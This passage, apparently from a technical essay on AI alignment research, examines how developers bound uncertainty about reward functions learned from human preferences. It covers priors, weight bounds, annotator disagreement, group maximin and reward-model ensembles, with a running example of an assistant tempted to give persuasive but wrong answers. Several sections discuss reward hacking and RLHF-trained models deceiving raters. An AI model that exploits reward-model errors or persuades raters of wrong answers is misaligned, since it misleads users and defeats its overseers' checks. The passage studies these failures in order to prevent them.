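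When the ambiguity is harmless in this sense, maximin can keep every equivalent objective in the set and still choose the best option. An option that is best under every candidate has at least as high a reward as any other option under each one, so its lowest reward is also at least as high. The candidates do need a common zero point. If they can differ by an arbitrary constant, no option's reward has a lower limit, and maximin can't rank the options. Judging options by regret avoids this problem because the constant cancels.

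The test depends on which options the system will have. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are good enough for computing the best policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an important exception, for the reason the gamble illustrates. Data that is good enough in one environment can also fall short in a new one. Suppose an expert's action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome explains the expert's behaviour as well as a reward of 3 for the first and −1 for the second. If the action always leads to the second outcome in the new environment, it is worth 1 under one objective and −1 under the other.

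They prove that this can happen wherever the two environments respond differently to an action. For any value that action could have in the new environment, some objective that fits the original data perfectly gives it that value. The theorem covers rewards learned from an expert's behaviour and assumes that these rewards can depend on the outcome of a step as well as the action. The assistant faces a simpler version of the same danger, because its queries are adequate only until someone gives it the option of a persuasive wrong answer.

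### Merging, bounding and priors

One test of a repair is whether it changes the detection error between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Merging objectives, bounding the weights and adding a prior all leave that error at 50%, because none of them changes the probability that either candidate assigns to any record. They can still change the decision, but only through what the developer assumes or already knows.

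Merging treats objectives as one if they recommend the same policy. It soundly removes constants and potential shaping without adding assumptions about the reward, but the developer has to know which options the system will have. In the assistant example, merging reduces the endless line to two groups. The dull answer is best when a is above ½ and the persuasive answer is best when a is below ½, with a tie at exactly ½. Merging doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups still recommend different answers.

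Researchers often handle this by studying a proxy that produces the same preferences as the true reward, instead of trying to recover the true reward itself. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do this for robot-control tasks in *UBP2*, adding conditions on the proxy's size and smoothness that their proofs need. This is reasonable if all such proxies lead to good behaviour. But on the assistant's original queries, a reward that counts only persuasiveness produces the same preferences as one that counts only correctness, so it qualifies as a proxy.

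Kallus's method assumes that such proxies all lead to the same policy. Kallus also gives a condition under which this holds even when the shape of the choice curve is unknown. There must be at least three possible answers, and the comparisons must include chains such as A with B, B with C, and A with C, over a rich enough range of gaps. Because the gap between A and C equals the sum of the other two, these comparisons determine the curve up to its scale. The assistant's original queries all have the same gap, so they don't meet the condition.

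Latham and Moharrami, like Zhu and colleagues, assume that the weight vector has a length of at most B, which rules out extreme weights. Along the line a + b = 1, this bound limits how far a can be from ½. The table treats a + b as known exactly.

| Bound B | Range of a | Worst case, dull or persuasive answer | Worst case, mixture | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0 |
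| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.82 to 1.82 | −0.82 | 0.5 | 0 |
| None | any value | no lower limit | 0.5 | 0 |

Without the mixture, an assistant will answer if its bound is 0.8 and refuse if its bound is 2, and no number of original queries would show which bound is right. Even at 0.8, the dull and persuasive answers tie, because the bound treats the two weights alike. To break the tie, the developer needs an assumption that treats them differently. For example, if the developer assumes that b is at most 0.3, then a is at least 0.7, and the correct answer beats everything else, including the mixture. This is a sensible assumption for an assistant, but it is the developer's own judgment about what people value.

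Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, develop a method for decisions of this kind. They separate the quantities that data can determine from the payoffs that data can only bound. Their rule takes the worst case over the payoffs and averages over the sampling uncertainty in the other quantities. For the assistant, this would mean using the data for a + b and a stated bound for a − b. A detection-error radius could still be useful for a + b.

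Their example also shows where the bound comes from. They use 14 trials from other populations to decide whether to offer job training to young men in Germany. This requires assuming a limit on how quickly the effect of training can change as populations become less alike. With an earlier study's limit of 0.025, no effect was consistent with all the trial estimates, so they raised it to 0.25. Data can rule out a limit that is too tight, but they can't determine which of the looser limits is correct. In the same way, the assistant's data rule out any B below 0.71, the length of the shortest weights that add up to 1.

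A prior has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. Suppose a developer's prior treats a and b as independent and normal with standard deviation 1, with means of 0.5 for a and 0 for b. This gives a 36% chance that persuasiveness matters more than correctness. A million original queries establish that a + b is 1, but the chance is still 36%. The developer's average for a is now 0.75, so the assistant gives the correct answer. If a colleague swaps the two means, the average is 0.25 and the assistant gives the persuasive answer.

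With enough informative data, two such developers would agree. But Christensen and colleagues stress that under partial identification, the choice of prior still affects the decision however large the sample is. A fitting procedure that favours small weights also has an implicit prior. Training several reward models from different random starts only draws more samples from a single implicit prior.

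### Changing the model of choice

A different assumption about how people choose can bring the error below 50% without any new queries. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how much worse it is than the best possible behaviour. For the robot that loses a point per step, two steps towards the goal and two steps away both total −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 choice. But moving away has a regret of 4 points, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the segment towards the goal 98% of the time.

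They prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of all possible segments identify a reward with the right optimal policies. They also collected human preferences in a grid-based delivery task, and the regret model predicted these better than the usual model did. This supports the assumption that people judge by regret, but only in one setting. The model also requires people to recognise good behaviour, which is hard when a task is beyond the rater's expertise.

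Developers can also model what raters see. In four small simulations in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that knew the simulated raters' beliefs found it in three. Ambiguity remained in the failed case and in one success, which the paper attributes to luck. When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In practice, though, nobody has a precise account of real raters' beliefs.

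### Asking different questions

The most direct fix is to ask people for a comparison on which the equivalent objectives disagree, such as the correct but dull answer against the persuasive but wrong one. The gap is a − b, which is 1 under (1, 0) and −1 under (0, 1), so people would pick the correct answer 73% of the time under the first objective and 27% under the second.

Ask seven such queries and go with the majority. The test is wrong if at least four of the seven answers point the wrong way, which has a probability of

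the sum over k from 4 to 7 of [ C(7, k) × 0.27^k × 0.73^(7−k) ] ≈ 9%,

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of seven. The error is the same whichever objective is true. So seven well-chosen queries achieve what a million of the original ones could not.

A full candidate set takes a few more queries, because it has to exclude many objectives, not just one. Suppose a + b is already known and people answer as if only correctness counts. After m of the new queries, the lowest value of a in the 10% set is about 1 − 2.9/√m. This value passes 0.5 at about 34 queries, after which a maximin assistant prefers the correct answer to the mixture. The radius in this direction depends on m, not on the original queries.

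New environments can reduce ambiguity, just as new questions can. Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together leave less ambiguity than either does alone, provided that each resolves something the other doesn't. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If a second environment allows a difference in features that the first doesn't, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but not from the second.

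Simulations tested this on 50 layouts of a small world that shared one reward, with 10 layouts held out. In the simpler of two domains, a teacher that chose both the layouts and the feedback produced a reward that led to the best possible behaviour on the unseen layouts. The same amount of feedback spread evenly across layouts did clearly worse. In the other domain, the agent had to avoid lava, but randomly chosen pairs of paths seldom differed in whether they touched it, so many comparisons provided no information about the most important feature. However, the teacher knew the true reward and used it to decide what to ask. A real developer doesn't know which important feature random comparisons are likely to miss, and the algorithms for choosing queries can search only among differences that the reward model can represent.

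The seven-query calculation also assumes that raters can tell which answer is correct. Suppose they care only about correctness but think the persuasive answer is 90% likely to be right and the dull one 40%. The gap they perceive is −0.5, so they pick the dull answer only 38% of the time. In about three out of four batches of seven queries, a majority of choices will favor the persuasive answer, and the developer will conclude that people value persuasion. More queries would make this mistake more likely. The judges in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, who accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, were in a similar position.

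For questions with checkable answers, the developer can give raters an answer key, and the 9% error applies again. *When Your AIs Deceive You* mentions combining a few expensive judgments, made with full information, with many cheap ones made without it. The informed judgments can separate objectives that the others leave at 50%. When nobody can check the answers, the developer has to rely on a bound or a prior.

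## Can disagreement among annotators set the size?

Developers who set a bound or choose a prior rely on their own view of what people value, but annotators' judgments are also evidence. If two annotators judge the same pair of answers differently, they may hold different objectives, and the developer could make the candidate set wide enough to include both. The set would then be wider on subjects where people disagree more. Collecting more labels wouldn't shrink it to a single objective, because real differences between people remain however well the developer measures them.

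### When pooled answers describe nobody

Suppose 60% of people hold the objective (1, 0), which counts only correctness, and 40% hold (0, 1), which counts only persuasiveness. The developer asks a conflict query, which compares a correct but dull answer with a persuasive but wrong one. The larger group picks the correct answer 73.1% of the time and the smaller group 26.9%, so the pooled share is

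0.6 × 73.1% + 0.4 × 26.9% = 54.6%.

A single Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled answers gives a gap between a and b of log(0.546/0.454), or about 0.19. The original queries still give a + b = 1, so the pooled fit is roughly (0.59, 0.41), an objective that no annotator holds.

With enough queries, the 10% detection-error set around this fit excludes everyone's actual objective. It drops (0, 1) after about 20 conflict queries and (1, 0) after about 40. At 10,000 queries, it contains only objectives with *a* between 0.57 and 0.62. No check on these votes would reveal the problem, because the pooled fit reproduces both percentages exactly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the effect of a pooled RLHF fit depends on the training data only through the share of votes in each query.

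The table shows what the answers are worth to each group.

| Answer | To the 60% | To the 40% | Average over people | Pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slick wrong answer (−1, 4) | −1 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Sound answer (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct but dull (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Persuasive but wrong (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a + b is known, a maximin assistant that uses the pooled set switches from the sound answer to the slick one at about 120,000 conflict queries. Most people would prefer a refusal to the slick answer. An assistant that applied maximin to the two groups' own objectives would give the sound answer no matter how many labels the developer collected.

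### Slips, unclear questions and different values

This argument assumes that people disagree because they value different things. They may also disagree because they misread an answer, click carelessly, or understand the question differently. A developer should respond to mistakes with more labels or a better model of choice, and to an unclear question with better instructions. Only a difference in values is a reason to add objectives.

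Anonymous votes can't show why annotators disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations whose anonymous votes would all split 50–50. In the first, everyone wavers between the answers. In the second, two equal camps never waver. In the third, nobody has a preference, and people toss a coin because the form requires a choice.

Asking the same person twice helps distinguish a population with different objectives from one in which everyone holds the pooled objective. In the 60/40 example, two different people give conflicting answers to the conflict query 49.6% of the time, while one person asked twice does so 39.3% of the time. If everyone held the pooled objective, both rates would be 49.6%. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between the rates is half the stable disagreement, which they define as the variance across people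 of their average answers, with each answer coded +1 or −1. Here the difference is 10.3 percentage points, and about 150 repeated pairs would distinguish the two populations with a 10% error. Adding a "no preference" option shows how many people have no preference.

In simulations, the vote shares were the same whether slips, stable disagreement or hidden ties dominated. A rule that used 512 anonymous labels per query performed near chance at deciding how to respond. Only a rule that also had repeat answers from the same people and an option to abstain reliably identified all three cases. The calculation assumes that people answer afresh each time, so someone who remembers a careless first answer and repeats it will appear to hold a firm opinion.

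*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that recovering how preferences vary across annotators requires rankings of three or more answers. A ranking helps much as a repeat does, by linking several choices to one person. Annotator identities link each person's choices across a whole dataset.

Even with repeated questions and annotator identities, a developer still can't tell values from consistent misreadings of the question. Suppose the 40% who pick the persuasive answer think "better" means "better written". They answer repeated questions as consistently as anyone else and form a clear group, but they may not want an assistant that puts style ahead of truth. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. They recommend interviewing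 annotators and testing whether groups respond to the same item differently. A developer could also reword the question and see whether the disagreement persists.

Evidence from Ghafouri and colleagues suggests that a lot of disagreement isn't about values. When an annotator in the PRISM dataset rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. The figure was 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given identical material clearly different scores. They attributed 25 to having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a genuine but unsettled view. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the split doesn't show how common each cause is among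 ordinary labels.

Removing inconsistent annotators may remove a point of view as well as noise, though. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the highly inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent people may be confused about harm, but someone who rates almost everything near 100 will also look consistent.

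Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, treat disagreement as a reliability problem. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, estimate how often each annotator reports it, and give less weight to disputed pairs. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, their method raised the share of pairs labelled as ties from 12% to 29%. One language model trained on the resulting data won 46.6% of its comparisons on a benchmark of hard user queries, up from 43.7%. With a different base model, the same change lowered the score from 78.2% to 77.1%.

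These benchmarks measure success against another model's answers, so they don't measure whether a minority was served well. In the 60/40 example, people in the smaller group pick the correct answer to a conflict query 27% of the time. If the method treated correctness as the hidden truth, it would mark these people as unreliable and shrink the set when it should widen it.

### An objective for each group

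The most direct way to use disagreement has three steps:

1. Record which person, or which group, gave each answer.
2. Fit a separate objective to each group. If the groups are unknown, guess who belongs together, fit an objective to each cluster, reassign people to the objective that best explains their answers, and repeat.
3. Train the system to maximise the lowest reward that any group receives.

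In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues introduced a version of this for language models. They proved a limit on how well a single reward can represent diverse preferences, then fitted a mixture of reward models and applied maximin to them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes another early method, by Ramesh and colleagues, which takes the group labels as given and minimises the largest training loss of any group. *MPO* (2025) points out that, in the MaxMin approach, balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and training several reward models takes a lot of resources.

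In the example, seven conflict queries per person are enough to sort people into the two groups with an error of about 9%, but not enough to give each person a separate objective. About 11% of people whose true gap is 1 will, by chance, pick the correct answer all seven times, and their best-fitting gap is infinite. A set drawn around individual fits would then be unbounded. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in simulated robot control, where individual objectives could serve users better than group objectives once each user had given enough labels.

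Each group's objective is an estimate, so a careful developer would draw a detection-error set around each one. If 10,000 conflict queries include 4,000 answers from the smaller group, the 10% radius for that group's gap is 0.09. More labels shrink this radius, but the distance between the groups' gaps stays at 2. Detection errors determine the size of each set, and disagreement determines the number of sets and the distance between them.

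Maximin over groups can still produce an odd decision. If the only options are the dull answer, the persuasive answer, a coin toss between them and a refusal, maximin again selects the coin toss, although 60% of people want only correct answers. A developer who weighted the groups by size would give the dull answer.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, allow choices between these extremes. In one experiment, they consider all mixtures of groups within a chosen relative entropy, or radius, of a baseline mixture. With a 60/40 baseline, a radius of 0.02 is enough to include equal weights, while including the smaller group's objective on its own takes 0.92. Disagreement supplies the corners of the set, but someone still has to choose the radius, which Ahmed and colleagues generally leave to experts or users.

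Their experiment used 8,000 film-review prompts with eight continuations each. Three constructed groups of annotators preferred detailed, concise and balanced responses, respectively. The robust method outperformed a standard one under most mixtures at every combination of training and test radius. But the smallest training radius, 0.01, gave the best results. At a test radius of 0.05, the robust method outperformed the standard one under 98.6% of mixtures when trained with a radius of 0.05, and under 93.4% when trained with a radius of 0.15.

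Larger radii more clearly reduced performance in 60 small artificial games, where the radius limited changes in the preference probabilities themselves. Policies trained with a radius of 0.4 had a lower worst-case value than the standard method in every game when the test radius was 0.05. The annotator groups and the games were artificial, so these results don't show what radius to use for real people.

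### A distribution of rewards for each answer

A developer can also keep one reward model but have it predict a distribution of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proposed this in *Distributional Preference Learning* to account for differences between people that the data don't record. A cautious system can then compare the low end of each answer's distribution and choose the answer whose low end is highest.

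In the 60/40 example, the slick answer and the sound answer both have an average reward of 1. The slick answer's standard deviation is 2.45 and the sound answer's is zero, so the cautious system gives the sound answer. Anonymous votes aren't enough to learn these spreads, because slips by annotators could explain the votes equally well. A separate distribution for each answer also doesn't record who is unhappy with it, so a system could make many choices that each look acceptable but disappoint the same people every time.

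In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) use annotator disagreement to learn a weighted collection of complete reward functions. If 70% of annotators prefer an answer, functions with 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. The method doesn't need annotator identities, and the researchers accept that infinitely many collections fit the same vote shares. They trained eight reward models on each of four datasets. Two to four models were enough to match the vote shares on new prompts more closely than any single reward that always sides with the majority. That is a weak baseline because it can only predict vote shares of 0 or 100%, while a Bradley–Terry model can also predict shares in between.

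The method assumes that each annotator has a fixed preference on every pair, so it counts mistakes as disagreement. In the assistant's original queries, people pick the worse answer 27% of the time. A perfectly calibrated collection must therefore give 27% of its weight to functions that prefer the worse answer, even though that answer is less correct and less persuasive, and nobody in the example holds an objective that favors it. An assistant that applied maximin to this collection would refuse rather than give the sound answer. This matters less for Halpern and colleagues, who use their collections to represent a range of views.

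### A penalty for disagreement

A third approach doesn't list any objectives. It gives each answer a score and subtracts an amount that grows with the disagreement about it. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, derive such a penalty from the same formula that Hansen and Sargent use for probability models:

robust score = −θ × log( the average over raters of exp(−rating/θ) ).

Here the imaginary adversary changes the weight given to each group of raters, with a penalty of θ per unit of relative entropy. For the slick answer at θ = 5, the adversary raises the larger group's weight from 60% to 80%, and the answer's score falls from 1 to 0.46. The sound answer's score stays at 1 because both groups rate it equally.

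They also derive a simpler rule, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. If the developer chooses the multiple to allow for sampling error, the multiple shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of ratings per answer. With a hundred times as many ratings, the penalty is a tenth as large, even if people disagree just as much. This version guards against a poor estimate of the average, but with enough ratings it stops protecting a minority. A fixed θ continues to protect the minority, but the developer has to choose it. Zou and colleagues tune their risk settings on separate data.

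They tested several versions on sets of candidate responses to benchmark prompts and used human ratings to judge the results. One version picks the least disputed response among those with nearly the best robust score. The responses it picked had an average rating of 8.08, compared with 7.56 for a rule that picks the response with the highest estimated average. The improvement was 0.13 in the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement and 1.04 in the fifth with the most.

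That is good evidence that disagreement can identify risky responses. But if the ordinary rule had known every response's true average, no other rule could have picked responses with a higher average rating from the same candidates. The gain in the average must therefore come from avoiding overrated responses, which is different from serving people with unusual values.

### Where disagreement provides no information

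In the assistant's original queries, both groups pick the better answer 73% of the time, because a + b is 1 under both objectives. Two different people give conflicting answers 39.3% of the time, and so does one person asked twice. The estimated stable disagreement is therefore zero, even though the groups want opposite things, and a million labels with perfect records of who gave them wouldn't change this.

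Disagreement can reveal differences only on questions that people have answered. Conflict queries separate the two groups, but a developer who knows to ask them has already found the missing direction. For any quality that no query tests, the set needs the same kind of bound or prior as before.

People can also agree and be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two biases that annotators may share: longer answers look more helpful, and people may prefer a fluent wrong answer. In the earlier example, raters who valued only correctness misjudged which answer was right, and picked the dull one 38% of the time. Two such raters disagree 47% of the time, as often as one rater asked twice, so in a repeat study all the variation would look like slips. A set sized by stable disagreement would then shrink to a single objective, and it would be the wrong one.

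*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) presents a method that discounts rewards when simulated annotators disagree or when several estimates of an action's value differ. Its justification depends on the explicit assumption that a reward's error is no larger than some increasing function of these two kinds of disagreement. In a small grid world with three tempting traps, the method cut trap visits in the last 100 episodes from 141 to 10. If all the annotators had overrated the traps equally, the part of the discount based on their disagreement would have been zero.

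A defender of the proposal can accept all this and use disagreement to set a minimum size. If a developer has good evidence that some people hold (1, 0) and others hold (0, 1), a set that excludes either is too small. Agreement doesn't justify making the set smaller, since people may not have been asked the right question or may share a mistake.

### Who should be able to widen the set?

The minimum depends on who takes part. A random sample of 20 annotators has a 36% chance of missing a group that makes up 5% of the population. It takes 59 annotators to have a 95% chance of including at least one member. Collecting more labels from the same 20 people doesn't improve the odds. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that a developer who spends a limited feedback budget to maximise average benefit can leave a subgroup's needs unmet, even when the budget could cover everyone's. Giving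 some groups more weight can correct this.

Including everybody raises the opposite problem, because one person can block the answer that everyone else wants. Suppose 999 people hold (1, 0), one holds (−5, 6), and the options are the dull answer, the persuasive answer and a refusal. Maximin over people rules out the dull answer, which the 999 prefer, because it is worth −5 to the other person. The persuasive answer and the refusal tie, since each has a worst case of zero.

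*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves that maximising the average can sacrifice a small group that is hard to serve, while maximin always takes such a group into account, however small. Maximin's sensitivity to small groups is an advantage if the unusual person has an allergy that makes a popular recipe dangerous, but a serious flaw if that person misunderstood the task or wants to disrupt the system. Repeated labels and interviews can help tell these cases apart, but they can't determine how much weight a sincere and unusual preference deserves.

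One compromise is to limit how much the group weights can change. With a relative entropy limit of 0.05, a 40% group's weight can rise to about 56%, but the weight of one person in 1,000 can rise only to 2.3%. The dull answer's worst case is then 0.86, so the assistant gives it. The same limit removes most of the protection for the person with the allergy, which is a reason to handle severe harms with a separate rule.

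Halpern and colleagues suggest removing reward functions that disagree with the population far more than the best single function does. They prove this needn't greatly reduce the match with vote shares. The guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. In their version of MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators side with the majority, so even the best single function disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. The theorem limits the weight of outliers only if they disagree more than twice as often, or over 74% of the time.

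Annotators may also exaggerate their preferences, which *Algorithmic Impact* proves can shift a pooled fit. If the 40% group in the example answered as though their gap were 3 instead of 1, the correct answer's share would fall from 54.6% to 45.8%, and the pooled fit would favour persuasiveness.

Group maximin creates the opposite incentive. If the smaller group's fitted objective were (0, 3), the assistant would equalise the two groups' rewards by giving the dull answer 75% of the time, so the smaller group would get less of what it wants by claiming to benefit more. A developer can rescale every group's objective to the same range, but doing so assumes that the groups care equally about the outcome. The developer can't test that assumption with comparisons between answers, because each person's choices show only how strong their preferences are relative to their own tendency to make mistakes.

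## Can disagreement among reward models set the size?

A developer can also look for disagreement among models. An ensemble is a group of reward models that learn the same task from different random starts or different samples of the data. The developer treats an answer's score as reliable if the models score it similarly, and as doubtful if their scores differ widely. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes this as the most common way to measure uncertainty in reward models.

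Ensembles are appealing partly because they work for large neural networks and require only several training runs. The ellipsoid from the Fisher information requires a matrix with a row for every parameter, which is usually too large to compute. Researchers typically apply a related method, the Laplace approximation, to only a small part of the network, such as the last layer.

### Turning scores into one number

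*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, by Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, starts from three rules that Coste and colleagues introduced for combining the members' scores:

- the mean score;
- the minimum score;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the developer chooses λ.

Taking the minimum applies maximin with the members as the candidate set. The third rule lowers an answer's score when the members disagree about it, without specifying a candidate set.

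Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2, the minimum is −2 and the variance is 2.56. With λ = 0.5, the third rule gives −0.08. Compared with a refusal that scores zero, the answer is therefore better under the mean, slightly worse under the third rule and much worse under the minimum.

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from the economists' penalty form. The formula is the one that Zou and colleagues apply to human raters, except that the adversary moves weight among reward models, at a price of θ per unit of relative entropy:

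robust score = −θ × log( the average over members of exp(−score/θ) ).

If θ is very large, the adversary can't afford to move any weight and the result is the mean. As θ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest scorer and the result is the minimum. In between, the formula expands into

mean − variance/(2θ) + further terms,

and the further terms vanish if the scores follow a normal distribution. The third rule is then exact, with λ = 1/(2θ). For the ten models above, the results are as follows.

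| Price θ | Weight on the two low scorers | Robust score | Mean − variance/(2θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 36% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | −1.60 | −3.92 |

In the last row, the approximation falls below −2, the lowest score any of the ten models gave, so no weighting of them could produce it.

The derivation doesn't explain why a developer should be cautious. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian reading of RLHF that leads to the same formula with the signs reversed, so that disagreement raises an answer's score. At θ = 1, the answer above would score 1.78. They choose the cautious version to prevent the system from exploiting errors in the reward model.

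### Where does θ come from?

Economists adjust θ until a test on the available data would have a chosen error rate in distinguishing the worst case from the baseline. Hahami and colleagues instead set θ equal to β, the penalty that RLHF usually places on each unit of relative entropy between the trained language model and the model it started from. They do this "for simplicity", and note that θ and β have different roles and needn't be equal.

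This saves the developer from tuning λ, but it makes the level of caution depend on an unrelated decision. A developer who halves β to let the language model change more during training also halves the penalty on the adversary, even though the evidence about the reward is the same.

A developer could calibrate θ as the economists do, by computing the worst-case reward of each answer in the queried pairs, converting these rewards into Bradley–Terry probabilities, and adjusting θ until the detection error reached 10%. But this would only limit distortions that affect the queried pairs. If the adversary lowers only the reward of an answer that nobody has compared, the detection error is 50% at every θ.

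### Twenty-five reward models

The formula also assumes that the members' scores represent the developer's real uncertainty, and an early test cast doubt on this. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave each member a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer, then trained the whole network on human comparisons of summaries. To measure the members' errors exactly, they repeated the experiment with labels from another model whose choice probabilities they knew. The correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. They suspected the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

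Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this idea directly. They pretrained five language models that were identical except for the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each five times on the same preference data with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models. They did this at three model sizes and for three tasks.

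The 25 models were nearly interchangeable on familiar data. The largest models predicted people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They differed much more when each had to pick the best of several new summaries. The table shows how often two of the largest models picked the same summary.

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining | Different pretraining | By chance |
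|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Models with the same pretraining also shared errors. On average, a model gave its highest-scoring summary out of 64 a score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave that summary 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. The gap between the first model's score and the others' was therefore about half as large when they had the same pretraining.

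Ensembles worked better when their reward models didn't share pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to judge how often the best of 64 summaries beat an ordinary one. The rate was 85.3% when a single reward model picked the best summary, 87.3% when the pick used the mean score of five models that shared pretraining, and 90.0% with the mean of five that didn't. Using the minimum score of those last five instead gave 88.3%.

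The differences were larger under RLHF with the smallest models. On a dialogue task, halving the training penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the judge's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 when training used a single reward model. With the mean of five separately pretrained models, it fell from 1.75 to 1.22. (The judge learned from the same preference data, so it may share some errors with the ensembles. A separate language model that had never seen those data also favoured the ensembles.)

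Even separately pretrained reward models sometimes made the same mistake. In the preference data for the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers used a list format. After RLHF, the share rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members. The labels gave little overall reason to reward lists, so the data seem to have left open how to score them, yet several members favored them.

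### Variance among models trained on the same data

More recent studies have measured the spread in more detail. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, scored benchmark answers with ten reward models trained on the same data. The table shows the average variance across the ten models, first for the preferred answer's score and then for the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. Scores run from 1 to 20.

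| Benchmark | Variance of the score | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

On reasoning questions, almost all the spread comes from offsets that raise or lower both answers' scores together. These offsets don't change which answer scores higher, but they can make the minimum rule useless, because the model with the lowest offset always supplies the minimum and the developer relies on that model alone. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

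The ten models were also less independent than they sound. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), the same researchers describe what appears to be the same ensemble. They partly trained one reward model on about 50,000 comparisons, froze everything except its final layer, and trained ten versions of that layer. Each member therefore has 2,048 weights of its own and shares about two billion parameters with the others. If the shared part fails to represent some quality of an answer, differences among the ten scores can't reflect uncertainty about that quality. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) makes the same criticism of an ensemble that predicts a robot's movements, whose members share 89% of their parameters.

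Reward models still vary somewhat when the full network is trained separately for each one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five random seeds and found that its overall benchmark score varied by about 0.011. On a subset that tests fine distinctions between answers, the score varied by 0.072. Five runs with the same seed varied by 0.008 on that subset, so most of the variation came from the random choices made in training.

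Reward models can disagree because they started from different pretrained models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, but started from either Llama or Gemma, two families of language models. The resulting reward models kept different value biases, which the study traced to the original language models. An ensemble built only on Llama, with members that differed only in their seeds, would miss this difference however many members it had.

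### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles of AI judges, which rate answers without being trained as reward models, provide a clearer measure of shared error. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item. Choosing better judges may not help much, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models that shared a developer or base architecture.

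Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by every judge in an ensemble can't be detected from the judges' scores alone. Each score is the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. Suppose all the judges overrate persuasive answers by the same amount. If we add this amount to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, the scores don't change, so they would be the same whether the judges are wrong or persuasive answers really are better.

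They also work out what disagreement does measure. For J judges whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ,

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

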